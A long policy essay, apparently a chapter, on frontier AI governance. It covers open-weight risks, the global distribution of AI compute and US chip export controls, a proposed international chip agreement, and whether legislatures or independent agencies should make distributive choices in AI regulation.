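The case for heavier safety duties on developers who release their model weights is strongest where the first serious incident would already be a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for acting in advance only when waiting for a first warning would be too late. It counts takeover by a superintelligent AI as such a case, but not criminals using open models to hack people. Biological weapons are probably such a case too. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly,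 while developing a defence would take years.

Glenn cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans that teams made with the internet alone and those made with a language model as well. This evidence is out of date because the models of 2026 are far more capable. A better trial would give one group of novices the best open model already available and another group the new model with its refusals removed. If the second group got no further, publishing the new model would add little danger. Developers could also pay skilled teams to remove a model's safeguards and record how much time and money it took. For hacking, the most useful evidence would be whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them in the months after a powerful open model is released.

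Even good evidence that open-weight models are dangerous would not settle who should bear the safety duties. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to some of it out of self-interest. Without such an agreement, a strict American rule could stop American developers from publishing a dangerous model while attackers downloaded a similar one from China.

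## Countries with and without computing power

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Rules on chips and training can therefore favour some countries over others, even when they apply equally to every country.

### Where the computing power is

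*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. Countries in the "Compute North" have the most advanced chips, which developers use for training. Those in the "Compute South" have older chips that can run models but are poorly suited to training them, and "Compute Deserts" have no AI chips for hire. TIME notes that these groups only partly match the usual Global North and Global South. The map leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, including many of those that train frontier models.

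More recent estimates track the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The estimate combines customs records with data on Chinese production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that customs records are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there provides roughly half as much computing power as the average chip elsewhere.

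Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the resale market inside China. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, but the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which had long been strong in traditional supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia,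 has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government control over the computing power inside. Five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they also build data centres abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares Switzerland, which hosts one position in the AI supply chain but whose companies hold nine, with Vietnam, which hosts four but whose companies hold one. The Vietnamese government can tax and inspect a foreign-owned plant, but the owner decides whom to supply.

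The NZ Herald reports that countries with little computing power find it harder to do some kinds of science, grow young companies and keep talented people. In the Herald, Lehdonvirta suggests that compute producers could gain influence over international affairs like that of oil producers. Their influence could be greater in one way, because countries can store oil for an emergency, but stockpiled chips soon become outdated.

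### How rules act on the distribution

American export controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them. The controls can cover chips made abroad if they depend on American technology, so buyers in controlled countries need a licence from the Commerce Department. Buyers who are refused one have few alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

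A limit on training would tend to preserve the current ranking of countries. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, countries whose companies already had models of that size would keep them, and the others would have to catch up or rent from abroad. Even if every country reached the limit, their computing power would remain unequal because the agreement would not redistribute chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, American data centres could run about seven times as many copies of the same model as Chinese ones, and four times as many as the rest of the world combined.

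When a project depends on imported chips, the supplying country can veto it. A parliament can approve and fund a national AI project, but the project stops if officials in Washington refuse the export licence. This veto is currently much weaker once the chips have arrived. Belfield describes a hardware feature called remote enforcement that would extend it. A chip would slow down or stop working unless it kept receiving signed certificates from another party, so whoever issued the certificates could shut down a data centre years after the sale.

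Control of a large market is another kind of power. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A large South Korean developer that earned a tenth of its revenue in Europe could face a fine of 3% of its total revenue, or 30% of what it earns there, even though South Koreans can't vote in European elections. The developer can escape the duties by leaving the European market, whereas a company that can't get chips has no similar option. Even a rich country may have little power of either kind. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain lacks both the EU's ability to shape markets and America's direct influence over the AI industry.

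### The Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which limited how much computing power most countries could import. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. All other countries faced caps. They included India, Brazil and Switzerland, as well as Poland, a member of both NATO and the EU. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models.

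For each middle-tier country, officials would presume approval of licence applications until the country had used up its allocation, then deny any more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The caps in the table come from 3DTested. The training times assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Middle-tier allowance | H100 chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
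|---|---|---|---|
| Small order without a licence | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| Country cap for ordinary buyers | 50,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| Country cap after an agreement with the US government | 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| Company validated by American officials | 320,000 | 9 days | 90 days |

Under the ordinary cap, a country could have trained a model above California's threshold, but only by using its whole allocation for one run of about two months. The leading developers had probably reached 10²⁷ operations by 2026. Keeping up with them would have taken roughly 320,000 chips, and a middle-tier company could import that many only by meeting American security requirements, so the rule gave the United States control over these countries' access to the frontier.

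Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, saying it would manipulate market outcomes and weaken American leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Kharon reports that the Trump administration scrapped the rule as too burdensome in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have taken effect. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including worldwide licensing without tiers, controls aimed at smuggling hotspots, and separate deals with individual governments.

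The administration replaced the Diffusion Rule piecemeal. In January 2026 it began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie. Officials also drafted, but never adopted, a rule requiring pre-authorisation for exports of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, this draft and a later export programme showed the outline of a global system for allocating AI resources with the United States at its centre. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until the Commerce Department formally repealed it in late 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

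Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This addresses a gap that the compute researcher Lennart Heim had described in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, where he noted that a company that can't import chips can still use chips in another country, such as Malaysia, over the internet. The rule also extends licensing to all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States.

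That exception is a large advantage for American companies. Suppose an American and a Malaysian company each order 10,000 chips for neighbouring sites in Malaysia, and each chip would rent for $2 an hour. The American company's supplier only has to report the sale. If the Malaysian company waits six months for a licence, it loses

10,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 182 days ≈ $87 million

in revenue, and some of its customers will probably go next door.

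The rule has a security reason. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. American courts can also punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But officials could have exempted any company that passed an inspection, whatever its nationality, so the preference for American owners looks like a choice about who benefits.

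The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the official announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Both answer to an elected president, so the choice was not made by a regulator insulated from elected officials. The decision is accountable to Americans, but not to the Malaysian company or Malaysian voters.

### A treaty modelled on nuclear controls

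Under a treaty, the importing countries would at least know the terms on which they could get chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would back it up. The system would work in four steps:

1. A country adopts domestic rules for frontier AI that meet the agency's standards.
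2. The agency checks compliance, at first from published documents and later through remote monitoring and perhaps inspections of data centres.
3. Members export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply.
4. A country that stops complying loses its supply until it complies again.

Only a few governments would have to agree for the restrictions to work, because the companies that control the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects rivalry and fear of espionage to hinder China's participation, so the agency might well start without it.

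The nuclear treaty accepts five countries as nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Critics say this unfairly divides countries that may have a dangerous technology from those that may not, and Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement would attract the same criticism. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, could resent losing access to them.

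The criticism is weaker for AI in one respect, because the Secure Chips Agreement has no permanent list of privileged countries. Any country that meets the standards could import chips and train frontier models. But Belfield projects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most countries could not afford that with or without the agreement. The agreement would mainly restrict countries that have the money but not the approved regulations.

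How long the division lasted would depend on who wrote the standards. Belfield expects them to grow out of joint work by national AI safety institutes, most of which belong to rich countries. If these institutes keep adding to the standards whatever the leading laboratories have just learned to do, a newcomer may always be a few years from complying. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a single public-private project. This would divide countries more sharply, because a country outside the alliance could follow every safety rule and still have no part in the project.

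Belfield replies to critics that export controls already exist, have support from both American parties and will probably continue, while the agreement would at least offer a way to get them relaxed. This is a good answer for countries that the controls already shut out, but a poor one for countries that can buy chips today without a licence, because the agreement would impose a new condition on them.

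### What countries without compute would get in return

Countries that gave up weapons under the nuclear treaty were offered help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Belfield likewise proposes that the AI agency both check compliance and promote access, for instance by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure. Such duties are usually worded weakly. Under its statute, the IAEA "shall seek" to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, so it can fail completely without breaking the statute.

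Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a French government commission proposed more specific compensation: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would be useful for research on local languages or diseases, but it would not pay for a frontier model. €500 million would cover about five days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

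One per cent could be worth much more if countries contributed computing power instead of money. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the contribution would be 171,000. Divided equally among 100 countries, that would give each one 1,710, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under five years. A single shared facility with all 171,000 could do it in 17 days, but its members would have to agree on who used it and when, and the host government could cut them off. Duke University describes this risk as dependency, in which countries that rely on someone else's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access.

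Chip suppliers can enforce the import restrictions in such a bargain by refusing to sell, but a poor country that never receives its promised share has nothing comparable to withhold. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by suspending the restrictions whenever contributions fell behind. The suppliers would probably resist that, since it would mean relaxing a safety rule because of late contributions.

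Countries without compute may still gain from the rules without any compensation, because an engineered virus would not stay in the country whose model helped to make it. Suppose a global catastrophe would cost a country $10 billion, and frontier AI rules cut its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. The rules are then worth

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year

to that country. If they also delay useful models at a cost of $20 million a year, the country is $30 million better off. With a tenth of the reduction in risk, the benefit falls to $5 million and the country loses $15 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show that a country with no AI industry can reasonably support strict rules or oppose them, depending on how large it thinks the danger is.

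Most of this benefit comes from restraining the companies, mainly in the United States and China, that build the most powerful models. Safety tests for their models would protect Kenya, for example, even if Kenya could import unlimited chips. Limiting Kenya's imports adds protection only if someone, such as a foreign company escaping regulation at home, might otherwise train a dangerous model there. Belfield calls a country that attracts such companies a "compute haven". This risk justifies requiring safety rules in return for large shipments of chips, but not fixed national caps.

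### Who could consent for the world

Opponents of delegation argue that elected bodies should decide who gains and who loses. When the choice is between countries, no elected body represents everyone affected.

Even if governments created a world parliament, it might not solve the problem. Majone held that legitimate redistribution requires a fairly homogeneous political community, which can be hard to find even within a single state. He pointed out that people in several European countries were increasingly challenging transfers to poorer regions of their own country. The world is much less homogeneous than Europe, so on this view no global body could legitimately impose a levy like "1% AI". But the same principle counts against the present arrangement, in which American officials decide how many chips a Malaysian company may buy. American export rules have also helped to produce the existing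 distribution of computing power, so it is not a neutral baseline.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that national parliaments would ratify it, so elected representatives in every member country would have agreed to its terms, including any transfers. The German Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 1993, when it upheld the treaty that created the European Union. It held that the member states remained "lords of the Treaties" and kept the power to leave.

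Majone accepts that ratification can be enough for bodies in which governments negotiate with one another. He thinks a supranational body also needs legitimacy of its own, because it sometimes has to act against the wishes of a member state or even of most of them. Ratification would probably be enough for an AI agency that only published standards and reports. An agency whose findings could cut off a country's chip supply would be closer to a supranational body. The right to leave would protect its members less than it protected Germany, since a country that left would lose its supply. Their consent would also not be fully free if the suppliers settled the terms first and left other parliaments to accept them or go without chips.

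A weaker agency also has a drawback, which Majone illustrates with pollution. If governments agree on heavy fines but each enforces them at home, regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic companies, and other governments may not notice. A government with a leading AI developer would face the same temptation. Majone would keep the stronger body and make it accountable by requiring it to give reasons for its decisions, letting courts review them and setting out how politicians can overrule it. He criticises the design of the European Central Bank because, with minor exceptions, governments can change its status only by unanimous agreement. A chip agreement could instead let a majority of members overturn a finding against a country, but this would help importing countries only if they had enough votes.

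The United Nations gives countries without much computing power a vote, but it has no power over chips. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy in its reports, and the dialogue can't bind anyone. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

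The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia, had taken the opposite position at its summit in Rio de Janeiro that July. Its leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for better access to the technology for developing countries. Sixteen months later, the United States extended its chip licences to five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia.

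## Whether distributive choices should be reserved to elected bodies

Within a single country, an elected body can represent most of the people who gain or lose from frontier AI rules, but that doesn't mean it has to make the distributive choices itself. A regulator can also consult everyone affected, and it may know more and have no election campaign to pay for.

### What an election gives the losers

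Suppose officials stop a company from releasing a model because tests show that it helps people build weapons. The company can dispute the tests, but if they are sound, the officials can use them to defend the decision. Now suppose the officials ban the publication of model weights because they think a small cut in risk is worth the loss to researchers. Evidence can't show that someone who values research more highly is mistaken. The officials therefore can't defend the ban on the facts alone, and if they are unelected, they can't claim that voters chose it. Legislators can at least say that every citizen had an equal vote on who decided, and that the losers can try to win the next election.

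The main difference between a legislature and an agency is that elections give people a chance to reverse a legislature's decision. Both can hold hearings, and an agency sometimes does so more carefully. The chance of reversal is modest for a small group such as a few thousand researchers, who can't swing a national election and have to persuade other people or join a coalition. The procedure is fair to them, but it doesn't guarantee them a better result.

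Tucker defends his criterion largely by appealing to voters' power to remove a government. In The Regulatory Review he writes that representative democracy separates how citizens feel about the government of the day from how they feel about the system of government. Voters who blame a party for a disaster can replace it, but they can't replace the head of an independent agency, so their anger may turn on the system itself. A catastrophe caused by a model that an agency had approved would severely test that separation.

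Tucker, like Majone, favors independent agencies because insulated officials can make more credible promises. He doesn't think expertise justifies insulation, since experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. But politicians find it hard to keep promises in every field, so without some limit his argument could justify handing most of government to agencies. Tucker recalls an essay in which the economist Alan Blinder suggested something close to that. Tucker himself would not delegate choices about distribution or basic values. He says citizens know this "instinctively", which won't persuade anyone with different instincts, and the point about removal is better support.

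One weakness of that point is that voters choose between whole programmes. Someone who dislikes a compute threshold will rarely change their vote over it when taxes and schools are also at stake. Electing the regulator separately would help. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) reports Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate's finding that elected utility regulators in American states tended to keep electricity prices lower than appointed ones. Direct election therefore seems to shift gains towards consumers, who have votes. Alesina and Tabellini suspect that the low prices reduced investment. An elected AI regulator might likewise favour cheap, popular models over precautions whose benefits nobody sees.

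### Preferences that form in public argument

Follesdal and Hix argue that people form many of their preferences through the contest between parties, so a democracy would almost certainly arrive at different policies from an enlightened technocracy. On this view, even a well-meaning agency could not simply survey citizens about frontier AI rules and carry out what they wanted, because many of their views are not fixed.

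Few voters have an opinion on whether duties should start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If one party argued that the higher figure would help start-ups, and another that the lower one would protect hospitals from cyberattacks, each would have a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's plan. Some voters would form an opinion as a result, whereas an agency that runs a consultation mostly hears from people who already have one.

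Follesdal and Hix also want policies to match public preferences reliably. A regulator may choose what the public would want, but the next one may not. Elections give officials a continuing reason to respond to the public. An organised opposition also shows people that they can reject a policy without rejecting the institutions behind it. Follesdal and Hix think the EU lacks such an opposition, and that people who dislike its policies therefore tend to oppose the EU as a whole. Tucker has a similar worry about unelected officials.

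Follesdal and Hix concede that argument does not always improve people's preferences. They accept constitutional limits on majorities, and delegation where it is needed to build trust. The political contest they value also has to take place. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill with no votes against, so voters there did not see two parties defend rival plans. When an elected body decides without public disagreement, voters can still remove its members, but they get little of that contest.

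### Paying the losers

A legislature can also combine policies. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a badly needed highway that would harm nearby property owners. A politician can combine the highway with compensation for the owners and still leave the majority better off. An official whose task is to build the best highway may build a better one, but has no reason to compensate anyone.

In one model, a policy affects two groups, and chance determines which one it harms. A politician who needs both groups' votes will compensate the harmed group. An official judged on total output works harder than the politician but compensates no one. The official's instructions can't specify the compensation in advance, because the people writing them don't know which group will lose.

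Legislators who wrote a frontier AI mandate before developers took up distillation could not have specified how to treat the companies that distillation helped. A legislature restricting open-weight models could fund university computing in the same bill, but an agency that only makes safety rules has no money to offer. The agency can soften the rule, for example by giving small companies more time to comply, but that may leave the public with more of the risk.

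### Central banks as a counterexample

Reserving every distributive choice to elected bodies would end the independence of central banks, because their policies have distributive effects. Dietsch considers losing that independence as bad as leaving those effects unchecked.

Dietsch (2020), in *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people's part in making decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decisions serve them. A central bank depends heavily on output legitimacy, so its legitimacy weakens when low inflation comes with harmful side effects. Dietsch considers two of these, greater inequality and environmental damage.

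The wider debate about central banks offers several ways to deal with such effects, and each has a counterpart for AI.

- A legislature can write distributive aims into the mandate. It might tell an AI regulator to choose, among rules that reduce risk equally, the one that costs small developers least. The regulator would still lack guidance where a slightly safer rule cost them much more.
- The agency can pursue its narrow goal while the government corrects the effects through taxes and grants. This keeps the agency's job simple. But people soon come to regard their gains as their own and resist giving them up, and a grant can't revive a start-up that closed two years earlier.
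- The law can restrict the agency's tools. It might forbid a central bank to buy the bonds of heavy polluters, or an AI regulator to cap the number of licences. A parliamentary committee could review how the agency used the tools it had left.

Tucker writes in *Finance & Development* (2020) that major distributive effects should be "cooked into the delegation", so that they follow from the legislature's decision and not from the central bank's discretion. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, shows that practice is far from this. The American statute gives the Federal Reserve goals for employment, prices and interest rates but no rule for resolving conflicts between them, and the Federal Reserve chose its own inflation target of 2%. Among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives its target from the treasury. The British arrangement shows that elected politicians can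 make more of the choice without setting interest rates themselves.

Dietsch's objection defeats the case for an absolute ban on unelected officials making distributive choices, but it doesn't show that an AI agency should have as much freedom as a central bank. Central banks got their independence because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, even if that causes inflation later. A government might be similarly tempted to waive a safety test when a leading domestic company is about to release a valuable model. But people can check a central bank's work against the inflation rate every month, whereas ten years without an AI catastrophe could mean either that the regulator was good or that the country was lucky. The public would therefore find it hard to tell whether the agency's independence was worth having.

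### Moravcsik's defence of insulation

Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, argues that bodies insulated from electoral politics can represent the majority better than elected ones. He argues that a small group with a lot at stake can dominate open politics while a large group with diffuse or long-term interests barely takes part. In trade policy, for example, organised industries win protection at the expense of consumers and other firms. He also defends insulation where decisions need expertise that few citizens will spend time acquiring, and where courts protect minorities from majorities.

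Frontier AI fits the argument about diffuse interests well. In the invented example used earlier, a safeguard cost a developer $100 million and spared other people $240 million of expected damage. Spread over 300 million people, the benefit is

$240 million ÷ 300 million = 80 cents each.

The developer will hire lobbyists to fight the rule, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator for the sake of 80 cents.

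Follesdal and Hix answer that the argument is incomplete. Insulation frees officials from electoral pressure, but it doesn't give them a reason to use that freedom for the public. Regulated companies lobby their regulators hard, which Follesdal and Hix think makes independent regulators highly prone to capture. Nothing guarantees that a public-spirited regulator will have a public-spirited successor.

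The two sides also disagree about how much voters could contribute. Moravcsik points out that the issues western Europeans cared about most were health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation, none of which is mainly handled by the EU. He expects a public debate on technical regulation to be badly informed. Follesdal and Hix reply that people ignore an issue partly because parties don't compete over it.

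Whether insulated bodies serve diffuse interests better is a question of fact, and the answer probably varies between agencies. But Moravcsik's argument weakens the premise less than it first seems to, because he describes most insulated institutions as ways to carry out impartially a bargain that others have already made. The EU he defends also had little money of its own, and its everyday laws needed between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes of national governments. An AI agency that enforced limits set by a legislature would resemble the bodies he has in mind, but one that decided how to divide the burdens would be making the bargain itself.

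### What voters would choose and what politicians keep

People might prefer to have an unelected official decide even how money is divided. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini ask whom citizens would put in charge from behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which group they will belong to.

Suppose three voters have $90 to share. A politician needs two votes, so he gives $45 to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official with instructions to be fair gives each of them $30. Behind the veil, a voter expects the same amount from the politician, because

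⅔ × $45 + ⅓ × $0 = $30.

But the politician's $30 comes with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, so anyone who dislikes risk prefers the fair official.

The politician also has less reason to work hard. Voters know how he divides the money but not how a challenger would, so they expect only an average share of $30 from the challenger. If the politician does a poor job and the total shrinks to $70, he can still give two voters $35 each and keep their support. The official's reputation depends on the size of the total, so having to divide it doesn't weaken her incentive to work.

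This result holds only if voters can instruct the official and trust her to obey. If she divides the money arbitrarily, she might give it all to one person, and voters who dislike risk may then prefer the politician. Alesina and Tabellini offer some evidence from India, where an independent commission and a commission of politicians both distributed money to the states. Stuti Khemani found that the independent commission's transfers were more consistent with the equity goals set beforehand.

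Politicians in the model keep redistributive tasks whatever voters would prefer, because dividing money helps them build winning coalitions. They are more willing to delegate tasks that may go wrong, since they can then blame the agency. This undermines the argument that distributive choices should be reserved to elected bodies because democracies nearly always reserve them. The Business Council of Australia proposed in 1999 that an independent agency set taxes within limits fixed by the legislature. The failure of such proposals may reflect politicians' interests more than the proposals' merits.

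Fairness is harder to define for frontier AI rules than for dividing $90. A fair official could give every developer the same duties, ask each for the same share of its revenue, or match duties to danger. Requiring a $5 million audit of every developer meets the first standard but not the second, because the audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Under the third, a small company with a dangerous model might pay more than a giant with a harmless one. An instruction to be fair doesn't settle which standard to use. If the legislature picks one, it has made the distributive choice itself, and if it leaves that to the official, voters have less reason to prefer the official.

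### Compensation and vested interests pull in opposite directions

Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians do better than appointed officials where losers need compensation, and worse where small, powerful groups have large stakes. Such groups can bribe either a politician or an official, but they can also legally fund a politician's campaign, and an appointed official has no campaign. Politicians are therefore easier to influence where courts are good at stopping bribery. The officials' advantage shrinks where bribery is common, or where companies can reward helpful officials with well-paid jobs later.

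Frontier AI has many possible losers, and a few companies have billions of dollars at stake. Suppose a ban on publishing model weights would make the public somewhat safer, but would also cost 1,000 small businesses $200,000 each, or $200 million in total, and raise the profits of a few closed developers by $600 million. An agency told only to reduce risk would impose the ban and leave the small businesses with their losses. A legislature could impose the ban and also levy $200 million on the closed developers to compensate the small businesses, which would still leave the developers $400 million ahead.

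But they would be better off without the levy, so they would have reason to spend up to $200 million to defeat it. If they succeeded, the legislature would produce the same result as the agency. The legislature could also do worse than the agency if tests showed that publishing weights added no danger, because the closed developers would still gain $600 million from a ban and could put some of it into election campaigns. The agency would have no reason to impose a ban unless the developers had found another way to influence it.

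The two findings don't settle whether a legislature or an agency should regulate frontier AI, because that depends on which problem is larger. Both findings also come from a model in which either the legislature or the agency has complete control. Alesina and Tabellini did not examine arrangements in which the two share a decision, such as a legislature voting on compensation after an agency finds a danger.

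### Who pays for delay

Defenders of elected bodies often accept slowness as a price of democracy, but the price doesn't fall on everyone equally. In the safeguard example, the developer was $90 million better off without the rule, after counting its own smaller risk of loss. Suppose companies release five such models a year and the legislature takes two years to act. The delay then exposes other people to

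10 × $240 million = $2.4 billion

of expected damage, and saves the developers $900 million. Nobody voted for this. Delay can hurt developers as well, as when an outdated compute threshold starts to cover companies far behind the frontier.

Keeping a decision away from regulators doesn't give it to voters unless the legislature takes it up. When the legislature doesn't, someone else tends to decide. Tucker observes in Finance & Development that during the pandemic the central banks of the United States and the euro area in effect stood in for governments that could not act decisively or promptly. Private companies can also make these decisions. Van 't Klooster finds it odd to object only to the power of central bankers when private banks, also unelected, decide who gets a loan. In AI, Anthropic decided for itself whom to trust with Mythos.

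A legislature that debates a rule and rejects it has made a choice, and an agency that imposed the rule anyway would be overruling it. But when a legislature is unable to act, it is hard to call the result a democratic decision. Follesdal and Hix note that in political systems where a proposal can fail at many points, single-issue groups can block what most people want, and they give American gun control and health care as examples. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, though, and an official who badly wants to act may treat every refusal as an inability to act.

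Giving the agency power to act may also make the delay worse. Tucker warns that politicians have less reason to act because they know technocrats will have to if the legislature does not. He would allow a central bank wider powers in an emergency only within a clear framework that includes a way back to normal. Similarly, a legislature could let an AI regulator impose a new safeguard for twelve months.

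If the safeguard lapses after the twelve months unless the legislature votes to keep it, the groups that blocked the law need only wait. If it continues until the legislature repeals it, the obstacles that blocked the law could also block a repeal, possibly for years. A lapse seems the better default for most rules, because it makes elected politicians take responsibility. There is a good case for a longer period where the first disaster could kill thousands of people, because a company can recover from a delayed release more easily than the public can recover from such a disaster.

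### A weaker premise that survives

Elected bodies should not be required to make every distributive choice, because no mandate can settle them all in advance. Van 't Klooster adds that how much discretion to give unelected officials is itself a political question, which legislatures should decide. On this view, a legislature that votes to let an agency choose is still exercising its authority.

Taken alone, this would make the premise empty, because every agency authorized by statute would pass. Tucker gives a reason to require more than a vote. He writes that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. If Congress directs an agency to regulate AI "in the public interest", a legislator can promise open-weight developers that the agency will protect them and promise their critics that it will restrain them. Voters who dislike what the agency then does can't tell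 which legislators were responsible.

A more defensible premise is that an elected body should openly decide which groups will bear the main burdens of frontier AI rules, or state which of those choices it is delegating, and should be able to reverse the result in practice. Agencies could still make many smaller choices, and temporary ones when waiting would be dangerous. The reason for this premise is that the losers can vote out the decision-makers, argue their case in public and try again only if an elected body is visibly responsible. The premise does not depend on legislators choosing more wisely or fairly than officials.

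A law would meet this standard if it let a regulator move the compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to keep roughly the ten largest developers covered. Voters could see who was meant to bear the burden, and could blame the legislators who chose that group. The law would fail the standard if it let the regulator set the threshold by its own idea of the public interest.

The EU is a borderline case. The Commission can amend its threshold, but the European Parliament and the Council, which both have elected members, can each block a change before it takes effect. However, Follesdal and Hix found in 2006 that European elections were mostly about national politics. If that is still true, voters who object to a new threshold have representatives with the power to block it, but little chance of voting them out for letting it through.

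## How large private stakes expose a regulator to capture

A regulator may end up protecting certain companies even when the legislature has openly told it that they should bear the main burden. The fourth premise of the argument against delegation is that this danger is especially great when elected politicians don't control the regulator.

### Why companies seek regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

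Stigler attributed capture to an imbalance that Moravcsik later saw in trade policy, where a few organised companies have more influence than many customers who each lose a little. The industry then gives political parties votes and campaign money in return for favourable rules. Because parties supply the regulation in Stigler's theory, it gives little support to the claim that unelected officials are especially easy to influence.

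If only the industry mattered, the regulator would let it charge a monopoly price. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman assumed instead that the regulator wants support from both producers and consumers. Support M falls as the price p rises, and it rises with the industry's profit π. The regulator raises the price until

(support gained per dollar of profit) × (extra profit per dollar of price) = support lost per dollar of price.

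At the monopoly price, a slightly higher price brings no extra profit but still annoys consumers. The regulator therefore stops below it.

The same reasoning applies to a safety review that developers want to shorten by five weeks. Suppose cutting each successive week gains the regulator 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of support from developers and loses it 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units from the public. The regulator cuts three weeks, because cutting a fourth would lose more support than it gained. If a serious incident doubles the loss of public support from each cut, cutting the third week would lose 10 units and gain only 6, so the regulator stops at two.

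Appointed officials do not run for election, so the mechanism that Stigler and Peltzman describe could be weaker for them, unless they depend on the industry for their budget or a later job.

### Wilson's grid

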